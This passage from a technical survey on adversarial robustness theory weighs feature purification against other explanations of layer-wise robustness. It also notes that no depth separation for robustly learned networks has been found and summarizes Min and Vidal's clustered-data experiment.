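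Feature purification predicts the layer-by-layer result, but so do other explanations. If clean training favors weak features that appear in many places, as in Li and Li's patch model, or averages the features of a class, as on clustered data, it could do the same with the outputs of a robust early layer. Telling these explanations apart would require looking for the dense mixture itself, but the theory defines that mixture relative to a known dictionary, and nobody has one for the hidden layers of a ResNet. The experiments therefore test only indirect consequences of purification. They make it a plausible account of deep image classifiers but don't rule out the other explanations.

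### Whether depth changes what gradient descent learns

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a depth separation for robust learning. Such a theorem would show that, on some data, gradient descent finds a robust deep network but only non-robust two-layer networks, or the reverse.

The closest results are about which networks exist. Three-layer networks with enormous weights can fit random labels more smoothly than any two-layer network of the same size, but there is no proof that gradient descent finds them. The exponential lower bound on network size for the worst data holds at every depth, so adding layers doesn't remove it.

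Clustered data is a natural place to look for a separation between deeper and two-layer networks, since a deeper network could in principle detect individual clusters first and then combine them. But in the only direct comparison so far, Min and Vidal's experiment with 20 clusters, both the four-layer network and the two-layer ReLU network fell well short of the best possible radius.
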